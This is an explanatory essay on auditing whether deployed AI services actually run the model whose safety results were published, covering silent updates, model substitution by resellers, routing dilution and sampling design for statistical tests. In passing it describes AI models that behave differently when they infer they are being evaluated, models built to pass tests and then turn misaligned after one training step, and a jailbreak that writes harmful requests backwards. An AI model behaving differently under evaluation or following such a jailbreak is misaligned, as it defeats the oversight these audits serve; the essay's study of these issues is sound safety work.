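# Auditing whether deployed AI systems run the version that was safety-tested

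## The gap between the tested model and the served model

An identity audit of a deployed AI system checks from outside whether the model answering users is the one whose safety results the developer published. Such audits are needed because hardly anyone runs a private copy of a leading model. Users instead send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and a data centre returns answers under a name such as GPT-5. Customers see little beyond the name and the answers. If a developer reports that a model refused dangerous requests in testing and now serves the public, outsiders can study the test results in detail but have no direct way to tell whether those results describe the system they are using.

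### What developers test and what users reach

A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights, usually with a date in its name. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual process, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it for safety and capabilities, and then deploys the frozen version, which people use for months.

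In an evaluation, researchers choose the prompts, fix the settings and score the outputs. The prompts are often handcrafted, synthetic or adversarial, as OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out, and models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. Test results can therefore mislead even when the tested and deployed models are identical. An identity audit does not address this problem because it checks only whether the two models are the same.

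*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what is typically behind a public model name: the weights, one or more system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), a retrieval pipeline that fetches documents, classifiers that look for misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The provider, meaning whoever answers the requests, assembles these when a request arrives and can change any of them on its own schedule. The served system is the whole assembly. The declared model, which is the exact version that the developer says it tested and now serves, is only one part of it.

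### How the two come apart

The plainest case is an unannounced update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. The motives can be ordinary, such as the safety fixes, cost savings and infrastructure changes mentioned in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later attributed this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and it reversed the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis observe that the model kept the same generic label throughout, so a researcher who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not know whether the findings still held.

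Test results may not hold after even a small update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that passing a fixed set of black-box tests guarantees nothing about a model's behaviour after an update. It also presents language models deliberately built to pass standard tests and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless training step. Nobody has shown that ordinary updates cause this, but the result means that a pass for one version cannot be assumed to apply to the next.

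To estimate how often providers change the models they serve, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one address at which one provider offers one model. The study tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to a single next token (a word or piece of a word) and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download the weights. Lambda and Nebius AI, among the providers asked about the changes, would not share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The changes remain suspected, and a shift in the probabilities does not reveal which part of the served system changed.

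Some model names are aliases, which the provider openly points at whichever snapshot it currently recommends. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed available while the system behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. Google and Anthropic both state in their documentation that their aliases move to newer versions over time. A customer who wrote "deepseek-chat" into a program in 2024 has used a succession of models since then, and DeepSeek's release notes were the only sign of the changes.

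A provider can also compress the same snapshot through quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits per number. This makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. Hosts seldom mention it. Of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI publishes the number format for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

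A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, if the system around it changes. A new system prompt can make a model refuse more or less often. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so GPT-5 can behave differently depending on where a customer buys access. Whether such differences count against the developer depends on which configurations its claim allows.

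Routing can also create a gap, because a router chooses a backend separately for each request. A developer may use one to try a new version on a fraction of its traffic. Routing is also the basic business of gateways, companies that sell access to many developers' models through a single account. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing the model for a whole stream of requests from "routing dilution", in which only some requests go to a different model. Dilution is much harder to notice, since most of the answers still come from the expected model.

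A provider can also cheat deliberately. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how customers pay for an advertised model but see only text, so a provider can cut its costs by secretly answering with a smaller model. Any model that answers in place of the declared one is a substitute, whatever the provider's reasons.

### What public documents connect

A developer could in principle close much of this gap by publishing enough documentation for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system now in service. Two reviews from 2026 looked for such documentation and found no complete example.

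*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* covers 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. To meet its criterion, a provider must publicly name the version it evaluated, show an identifier in the API for what it is serving, and explain when a change in behaviour triggers a new evaluation or narrows an old safety claim. No provider met all three requirements. The reviewers also probed live services and found that behaviour varied with language within a single deployment, between endpoints offering DeepSeek V3, and over 30 days of repeated queries. They could not determine why, because no public information linked those services to a particular evaluated version.

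Abraham and Bucknall's review covers a partly different sample with a more detailed set of questions. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, using 29 questions for the developers and four more for the hosts. One person did all the scoring, from public documents and ordinary API access, and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, though a second independent scoring would have been stronger. Where every company scored zero on a question, the pair searched for counterexamples. A zero means only that outsiders cannot see something, and the company may well keep the record internally.

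None of the nine had a complete chain linking the snapshot the developer evaluated, the identifier the API returns, and the content policy that governs that snapshot.

Only Anthropic got credit for naming the snapshot it evaluated, and the credit was partial. It uses fixed identifiers, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the report that accompanies the release) states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest values across several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Those figures are arguably the right ones for estimating a worst case, though they do not describe the model that customers get. Most other developers refer to a model family or variant instead of a snapshot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main but does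 not match them to the dated snapshots in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

The usage policies cover each company's service as a whole, and no policy document in the sample applies to a particular model snapshot, so an outsider cannot tell which rules governed the model when it was tested.

For an auditor, the most serious break is between the model's identifier and the system actually running. An API response usually includes the model's name, but the provider supplies it. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer with a public mechanism for checking that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name match what the developer evaluated. A company could quickly fix the other two breaks by adding a snapshot name to one document and a version number to another, but editing documents would not show that the weights behind gpt-5-2025-08-07 are the ones OpenAI tested.

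Richer metadata has not solved this so far. OpenAI's API has returned a code called system_fingerprint that is meant to track the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of it for six model names over two months, and no name kept a stable fingerprint, not even the dated snapshots. These changes are weak evidence that the model itself changed, because by their definition new serving software or hardware can be enough to make a new configuration. But the instability means a customer cannot use the code to confirm that the system tested in March is the one answering in May.

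The host Replicate offers better identifiers. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes when they change, and it keeps old versions available under their hashes. Customers still rely on Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Those who want to test the model themselves may also face contractual limits, since six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it.

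### Evidence that substitution happens

Missing paperwork does not show that anyone serves the wrong model. The direct evidence on that comes from studies of resellers.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developer does not sell. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three of them, labelled A, E and H, testing eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At three more, the closest match was the advertised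 model, but the answers were unusually different from the official ones.

| Model on sale | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as claimed | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as claimed |
| GPT-5-mini | as claimed | as claimed | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as claimed |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
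| Gemini-2.5-pro | as claimed | as claimed | as claimed |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as claimed | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as claimed | DeepSeek-Chat |

Of the 11 mismatches behind the headline percentage, four point to another company's model, as one would expect if a seller were substituting something cheap. Another four point to a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting. LLMmap may have confused related models in these cases. To measure its error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three not. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and wrongly passed the others 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so 11 mismatches are far too many to be error alone. But the check did not include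 GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, so mismatches involving those two could still be errors.

For GPT-5, the closest match at A and E was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's. A nine-billion-parameter model should do much worse, so the true backend was probably a third model, with GLM-4-9B only the nearest entry in the database. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of what was running or what the seller intended.

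A service could also pass the fingerprint check and still perform differently from the official model. All three services passed the check for Gemini-2.5-flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through each of them, compared with 84% through Google directly. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. Under a jailbreak that writes the harmful request backwards, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so a safety test run through one of these services would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

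Commercial gateways show a similar spread. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from 24 models queried through the developers' own APIs. They then asked models at 10 unnamed gateways 55 questions, five times each. The classifier recognised 97% of the responses that came directly from OpenAI as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the rate ranged from 13% to 97%, with three below half and four above 90%. Lin and colleagues say the low rates suggest that gateways may be sending requests to other models, but they caution that the results cover only one period and that the causes are unconfirmed.

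None of this is evidence against the developers, because both studies used the developers' own APIs as the standard of comparison. If a developer had secretly answered some requests with a cheaper model, those answers would have become part of the standard and gone unnoticed. The documented problems with developers are milder. They update models under unchanged names, re-point aliases (often with notice), and publish identifiers that outsiders cannot check. Resellers have a motive to substitute other models, and some test results suggest that some have done so. Nobody in this literature has documented a developer covertly substituting another model for its own dated snapshot, but nobody has run most of the tests that would detect it.

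### The mixture model and the terms of a test

An auditor who wants to run one needs a precise statement of what honest and dishonest service look like. Take any prompt. The declared model could answer it in many ways, some likely and some rare, and P stands for that whole distribution of possible responses. R stands for the corresponding distribution of the substitute, or of all the substitutes pooled together if there are several. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, the responses that come back follow

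served = (1 − ε)P + εR

The diluted share, ε, is the fraction of requests answered by a model other than the declared one. At ε = 0 the declared model answers every request, and at ε = 1 the provider has replaced it entirely. If a router sends one request in twenty to another model, ε = 0.05. The formula treats the diverted requests as a random draw from the traffic, but a provider could divert them by hour, customer or topic, so auditors have to allow for that when choosing which requests to sample.

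Lin and colleagues' classifier recognised 97.1% of genuine GPT-5 responses and 70.9% of those from one gateway. If a substitute's answer never passes for GPT-5, the genuine share is 0.709 divided by 0.971, or about 73%, and ε is about 27%. If the substitute sometimes passes, the true ε is higher. But ε could be zero if the gateway forwards everything to GPT-5 and adds instructions that make the classifier misidentify responses, so an auditor can estimate ε from the recognition rate only after ruling this out.

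A substitute model that handles a small share of requests is hard to detect because the served mixture differs from the declared model P by ε(R − P), the difference between the two models multiplied by the substitute's share ε. Suppose the declared model opens 2% of its answers to some question with a certain phrase, and the substitute opens 42% that way. A few dozen responses from each would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if the substitute handles 5% of requests, the phrase opens 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 42% = 4% of the served responses. The auditor now has to distinguish 4% from 2%, and samples from the declared model alone will sometimes reach 4% by chance.

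The verdict therefore has to be statistical. The auditor starts by assuming that the service is honest (ε = 0) and rejects this assumption, called the null hypothesis, only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor collects responses, computes a score, and flags the service if the score passes a threshold chosen beforehand.

An audit can flag an honest service, which is a false positive, or pass a diluted one, which is a miss. The false-positive rate, written α, is the probability of flagging an honest service. Power is the probability of flagging a service whose diluted share is at least as large as the audit was designed to catch. With a fixed number of responses, a stricter threshold for flagging leads to fewer false positives but more misses. Collecting more responses, or more informative ones, can reduce both.

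A power figure means little without the share of requests that went to the substitute model. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled check, LLMmap missed 5% of the dishonest cases, which is 95% power when endpoints send every request to the substitute (ε = 1). The same procedure would catch far fewer services that divert only one request in twenty.

Suppose a developer publishes safety results for one dated snapshot and says that this snapshot answers every request to its API. This claim allows no exceptions (ε = 0). An auditor decides that 5% is the smallest diluted share the audit must reliably catch. On a service with ten million requests a day, that share would mean half a million answers a day from something other than the tested model. The auditor wants 95% power at that share and a false-positive rate of 1%. Over many audits, about 1 in 100 honest services would be falsely accused, and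 about 5 in 100 services diluted at 5% would be missed. The 5% share and the 5% chance of a miss are separate choices that happen to have the same value. A developer that diverts 2% of its traffic has also broken its claim, but an audit with these settings is much less likely to catch it, so an auditor who cares about 2% has to set that as the target before collecting any responses.

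## Defining the claimed share and sampling the traffic

If a developer promises to serve every request with one snapshot, an auditor has little to interpret. But Anthropic and OpenAI both deliberately send some requests to a different model, and a developer that does this can claim only that a model serves a certain share of its traffic. "This model serves 95% of traffic" has no definite meaning until the developer states what it is counting, which products, regions and period the claim covers, and which exceptions it allows.

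### What a share claim has to state

Suppose the claim covers a fixed set of requests. Give request i a weight wᵢ, and let zᵢ be 1 if a substitute answered it and 0 if the declared model did. The diluted share is then

ε = Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To count requests, the auditor gives each one a weight of 1. To count tokens, the auditor weights each request by the length of its answer. To count users, the auditor sums over people instead of requests and sets z to 1 for anyone who had a substitute answer at least one of their requests. The products, regions and dates in the claim determine which requests enter the sums.

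These choices matter a lot for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, because another model sometimes answers in its place. Misuse classifiers screen each request and can stop Fable 5 from answering. In the Claude apps, a model from the less capable Opus line then answers, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming that model. Programmers who use the API get a refusal unless they have turned on the fallback. If they have, the response names the model that answered and a separate entry marks the handover, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback, so if Fable 5 is overloaded, the customer gets an error message.

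In a declared fallback like this one, another model answers for a reason the developer has published, and the response carries that model's name. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". Outside testers got very different numbers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, counted the tasks on which Fable 5 fell back, and three months later it counted output tokens for the successor, Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports figures from two more testers, Vals AI and the team behind the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

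| Who counted | Unit | Population | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | sessions | early use of Fable 5 | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | tasks | ten benchmarks | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | tasks | long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Vals AI | questions | biology and cybersecurity | nearly 100% |
| Artificial Analysis | output tokens | benchmarks, Fable 5.1 | about 4% |

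These figures can all be correct. Benchmarks contain far more science questions than ordinary conversations do, and the classifiers target biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The last row uses a different unit and a different model from the second, so comparing the two does not show that fallbacks became half as common.

A share of sessions is a poor guide to the share of requests, even for the same traffic. Suppose 950 of 1,000 sessions (95%) involve no fallback and contain 8 requests each, while the other 50 involve a fallback and contain 40 requests each, for a total of 9,600 requests. If Opus answers one request in each of those 50 sessions, it answers 0.5% of all requests. If it takes over halfway through each session and answers the remaining 20, it answers 10.4%.

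The second pattern is realistic because in the Claude apps the model selector stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. A developer could count those later messages as diverted Fable requests or as ordinary Opus requests, and should state which in the claim. Some answers come from two models, because when a classifier interrupts an answer that the API is already streaming, the fallback model continues from the text written so far. Such an answer can be divided between the models by counting tokens, but a developer who counts requests needs a rule for how to classify it.

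The period and the products matter because the rules for switching change. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until they did, the fallback rules for the same model could differ depending on where customers bought it. Switching can also depend on capacity limits. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 told Plus and Go subscribers that their chats would switch to a "mini" version after 160 messages in three hours. For free users, the limit could vary with the market, the state of the system and their own usage. A share measured among light users in one country may therefore be wrong for heavy users in another.

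Some published claims are too vague to test. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that reroute suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. According to the guide, OpenAI was still adding notices about the rerouting to its products. Until a product had these notices, its users could learn which model had answered only from the request logs, if they had access.

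A developer could make its claim testable by stating that from September 1 to 30, in its own apps and API and in all regions, snapshot X answered at least 95% of the requests that named it. The developer could also state that a listed fallback model answered the rest, only after a safety classifier had flagged the request, and that every such response carried the fallback model's name.

An auditor can check the 5% allowance by counting labels. Checking whether all the unlabelled responses came from snapshot X is harder. For a claim like this one, ε is only the share of requests that another model answered outside the declared exceptions, and its claimed value is zero. The allowance still needs a ceiling, because the provider writes the labels and could otherwise save money by flagging harmless requests and sending them to a cheaper model.

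### Refuting a claim and accepting it

Most published audit methods look for evidence against the provider. IRIS, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, tests the null hypothesis of honest service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests the stricter null hypothesis that the served and reference models have the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt. A difference on one prompt makes that hypothesis false, so rejecting it shows that something differs but not how much traffic is affected.

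If such a test finds nothing, the claim may still be false, because the test may have been too weak to refute it. Suppose a provider secretly diverts 5% of requests and an auditor collects five responses. Even an auditor who could recognise every substitute answer would see none in 77% of such audits (0.95⁵). Publishing "no evidence of substitution" after five responses would be accurate but would give the provider's claim very little support.

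A regulator deciding whether to rely on a developer's safety results needs the opposite test. The null hypothesis is that the diluted share is at or above some limit, say 5%, and the auditor accepts the claim only if the data make that hypothesis implausible. With little data, the auditor does not accept the claim, which is the right result for someone who wants assurance. No sample can prove that ε is exactly zero, because it would almost certainly miss a single diverted request among millions, so the auditor can accept only that ε is below the limit.

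*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. When an auditor tries to refute a claim, the presumption favours the developer, which seems fair before a public accusation of fraud. When a regulator decides whether to accept a claim, the developer has to overcome the presumption, either with its own evidence or by giving an auditor enough access to collect it.

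An auditor can report on both questions with a confidence interval, a range of values for ε that are compatible with the data. If the interval runs from 1% to 3%, the auditor can reject the claim that the snapshot answers every request and accept the claim that it answers at least 95% of them. An interval from 2% to 9% also rules out the first claim but leaves the second undecided, so the auditor should report the second as inconclusive, which a pass-or-fail report would not allow.

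### Where the responses come from

The diluted share also depends on whose requests the auditor examines. Zhu and colleagues let the probability of diversion, q(x), vary with the prompt x and with earlier interactions. The diluted share is the average of q(x) over a population of prompts. Suppose a router diverts every biology question and nothing else, and biology makes up 4% of what users ask. Then ε is 4% for users, but an auditor who asks only for random digits, as IRIS does, would measure zero.

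**Requests the auditor sends.** Responses to these requests are the easiest to analyse, because the auditor knows the full prompt and the requested settings and can put the same prompt to a reference model. They measure the service the auditor receives, so extending the result to other customers requires assuming that the provider treats the auditor's accounts like theirs. Providers openly treat some accounts differently. Anthropic's help page on Opus 5 mentions "account trust signals" among the factors the company is building into its safeguards. OpenAI states that extra checks on some cybersecurity and biology requests depend on the request and the account's recent activity. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone apparently on the company's staff adds that account activity can temporarily limit access to some models even on a paid plan,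 but declines to give details of the checks. A provider may well treat a week-old account that sends hundreds of strange prompts unusually without intending to deceive the auditor.

A dishonest provider could go further and send anything that looks like a test to the genuine model. To counter this risk, Zhu and colleagues use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and send each one to the provider only once. The account that sends the prompts can still look suspicious, so an auditor can recruit existing customers to send them from their own accounts, which have normal histories and subscriptions.

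Conversations donated by users come from real accounts, contain real questions, and can predate the audit. But users decide whether to donate, which can bias the sample. If a service diverts 2% of conversations and people are five times as likely to donate a diverted one because the answer annoyed them, diverted conversations make up 9.3% of the donations. Donated conversations also tend to lack the hidden system prompt, the user's stored memories and the sampling settings, all of which the auditor needs for a fair comparison with the declared model. Complaints can help an auditor decide where to look, but they are a poor basis for estimating the diverted share. Auditors can reduce the bias by recruiting donors before anyone knows of a problem and collecting all of their conversations from then on.

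**Random draws from the provider's logs.** A log is the only one of these sources that can represent everyone's actual traffic, because the auditor can give each request a known chance of selection. The log may also record which server and which weights handled each request, so the auditor has less to infer from the text. But the provider keeps the log and could omit or rewrite entries, so the result is only as trustworthy as the commitments that prevent this. Privacy and deletion are further obstacles. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period when it launched Fable 5, covering all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' clouds, and promised to use the data only for safety-related purposes. To sample a month of Fable traffic at random, an auditor would have to draw the sample before the entries were deleted, and Anthropic would have to agree that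 an identity audit counts as safety work.

An auditor can also combine sources by drawing prompts from the logs, removing personal details, and having recruited customers resend them. The sample then reflects what people ask, and the requests come from accounts that look normal. However, it shows how the service behaves on the day of the audit, not how it treated the original requests.

### Drawing the sample

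In a simple random sample, every request in the population has the same chance of selection, so only someone with a complete log can draw one. If the true diluted share is 5% and the auditor draws 1,000 requests, the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. This calculation and those below assume that the auditor can always tell which model wrote each response. No real test is that good, so they describe the best case.

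An outside auditor can imitate this design by choosing prompts and sending times at random. Random times matter because results from prompts sent on one afternoon apply only to that afternoon.

**Stratified sampling.** A simple random sample may contain almost nothing from a small product or a quiet region. A stratified design first divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. If stratum h carries a fraction Wₕ of the traffic and has a diluted share εₕ, the overall share is

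ε = Σ Wₕεₕ

Product, region, account tier and hour are the obvious ways to divide the traffic, since providers change their systems along the same lines. In ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu editions, for example, each workspace's settings determine which models its members can choose and whether the fast "Instant" option can switch to a higher level of reasoning. In an April 2026 post about quality problems in its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic said that several changes had each affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and that together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. An auditor who mixes all the traffic together would have the same trouble telling separate changes apart.

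Topic can matter just as much. When Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as wrong answers instead of letting Opus retry them, the overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. An audit that reported only the overall score would have missed almost all of the safeguards' effect.

The simplest way to divide a sample among strata is in proportion to their traffic, but this leaves small strata nearly unexamined. A region with 2% of the traffic gets 20 of 1,000 draws. If the provider diverts 5% of that region's requests, all 20 draws will come from the declared model in 36% of audits. The auditor can instead take 200 draws from the small region and 800 from everywhere else, which makes a complete miss there extremely unlikely. The formula above still gives the correct overall share because it weights the small region's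 result by its 2% of traffic, not its 20% of draws. The overall estimate is less precise, however. If the diluted share is the same everywhere, the 1,000 draws estimate it about as well as 832 proportional draws would.

Four products, five regions, four account tiers and 24 hours make 1,920 combinations, which is more than the number of draws, so not every combination can have its own sample. A sensible auditor reserves separate samples for the divisions that the claim mentions or where a hidden problem seems most likely, and spreads the draws evenly over the rest.

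**Two-stage sampling.** Outside auditors need accounts to send requests, and each new account takes money and effort to set up. The natural design is therefore to choose accounts first and then several requests from each. An auditor sampling from logs may do the same to open fewer customers' records.

The way the auditor selects accounts in the first stage determines whether the sample represents users or requests. If every account has the same chance of selection and contributes the same number of requests, a person who writes once a day counts as much as a company that sends a million requests, which suits a claim about users. For a claim about requests, the auditor should select accounts with probability proportional to their traffic, then take an equal number of requests from each. An account with twice the traffic is twice as likely to be selected, but each of its requests is half as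 likely to be taken once the account is selected, so every request has the same overall chance of entering the sample.

Requests from the same account also tend to be routed the same way, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency. At ρ = 0, knowing how one request was routed does not help predict how the next was routed. At ρ = 1, a substitute answers either all of an account's requests or none of them. If ε is 5% and ρ is 0.2, then after the auditor finds one diverted request in an account, the chance that another request from that account was also diverted is ε + ρ(1 − ε), or 24%.

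Correlated requests carry less information than independent ones. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and b the number of requests per account. The total for one account has variance bσ² from the individual requests, plus b(b − 1)ρσ² from the pairs among them. Dividing this by bσ², the variance that b independent requests would have, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

The auditor divides the number of requests by the design effect to get the effective sample size, the number of independent requests that would be equally informative. With 20 requests per account and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 1,000 requests are as informative as about 208 independent ones.

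| Accounts | Requests per account | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 10 | 100 | 20.8 | 48 |

Every row uses the same number of requests. Sending more requests from the same accounts helps less and less, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of accounts divided by ρ. Fifty accounts at ρ = 0.2 give at most as much information as 250 independent requests, even if each account sends a million. An auditor seldom knows ρ in advance and has to estimate it in a pilot study or plan for a high value.

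One reason ρ may be high is sticky routing, which keeps sending a conversation or an account to the backend that handled it before. For about an hour after a Fable request on the API falls back, Anthropic's system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. An auditor can avoid this by starting a new conversation. That would not have worked with OpenAI's first checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, which applied to whole accounts, though the company planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests. An auditor who does not know which kind of routing is in use should assume it applies to whole accounts and spread the sample over many accounts, with few requests from each.

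In the extreme case, a router permanently sends 5% of accounts to a substitute. An auditor with one account then has a 95% chance of never reaching the substitute, however many requests that account sends. With 50 accounts, that chance falls to 8%.

If the claim is that ε is zero, sticky routing makes the audit more likely to miss diverted requests. It doesn't make false accusations more likely, because an honest service has no diverted requests to cluster. If the claim has an allowance, such as "at most 5%", sticky routing makes both errors more likely. An auditor who treats 1,000 requests from 50 accounts as independent would report a standard error of 0.7 percentage points when the real figure is 1.5. IRIS assumes independent draws, so its calculations overstate the audit's power for a sticky service unless the auditor collects the responses from separate accounts.

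### The misrouted requests of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a routing fault. On August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could take in far more text at once, with a context window of a million tokens. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on September 18.

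The routing was sticky, meaning that once a request had reached the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than the averages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. This was larger than the share of requests misrouted even in the worst hour, as expected when each person sends many requests and is counted as affected if any one of them is misrouted.

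Anthropic attributes the episode to bugs and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The postmortem describes requests sent to the wrong type of server, not to a different model, and does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. A claim about the weights alone might therefore have remained true throughout, but a claim about the whole served system, with the long-context servers reserved for long requests, would have been false from August 5.

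Whether a share claim is true also depends on the period it covers. Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position had claimed that at least 95% of August's requests went to the right servers. Even if the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16% had applied to all of the last three days, the average for the month would have been only about 2.2%, assuming equal traffic every day. The monthly claim would have been true, but the same claim made for every hour would have been false on August 31.

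The number of separate conversations would have mattered more to an auditor than the number of messages. In the early phase, 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If routing was completely sticky within a conversation, an auditor who sent 1,000 messages in one conversation would have had a 99% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Dividing the messages among 50 conversations would have lowered that chance to 67%. With 1,000 separate conversations, the auditor could have expected eight misrouted requests, and the chance of getting none would have been about 1 in 3,000. If routing also depended on the account, the auditor would have needed 1,000 accounts for the same result.

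The choice of platform would have been just as important. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, through Bedrock and Vertex AI. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and at that rate a sample of 1,000 independent requests would have missed it about one time in six. On Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, and an audit of ordinary size would have found nothing. An auditor who tested only Vertex AI and applied the result to Claude on every platform would have missed the fault entirely. A stratified design, with a separate sample for each platform, would have shown that the fault was concentrated in Anthropic's own service.

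A single audit in July would have correctly passed the service, but its result would have been out of date by August 5. Spreading 1,000 requests evenly over August would have put only one or two in the worst hour. Daily batches are better for detecting such a fault. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a batch of 200 independent requests contains one or two misrouted ones, and on a day when the rate averaged 8% it would contain about 16, an increase that is hard to miss.

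All of this assumes that the auditor could recognise an answer from the wrong server, which Anthropic's own tests could not do reliably. Before releasing changes widely, the company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the changes with small groups of users. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like normal variation until late in the month, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

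Sampling the routing records at random would have avoided the problem of recognition. Anthropic later calculated the misrouted shares, so it presumably had records of which servers handled which requests. An auditor with a few thousand of those records could have compared each request's length with the type of server that answered it, without reading any conversations. Anthropic's remedy was to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

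## Reference samples from the tested model

To judge whether the declared model wrote a response from the service, an auditor needs a reference sample, a set of responses known to come from that model. The reference sample stands in for P, the declared model's distribution of responses, so any error in the sample affects the verdict.

### Which version was tested

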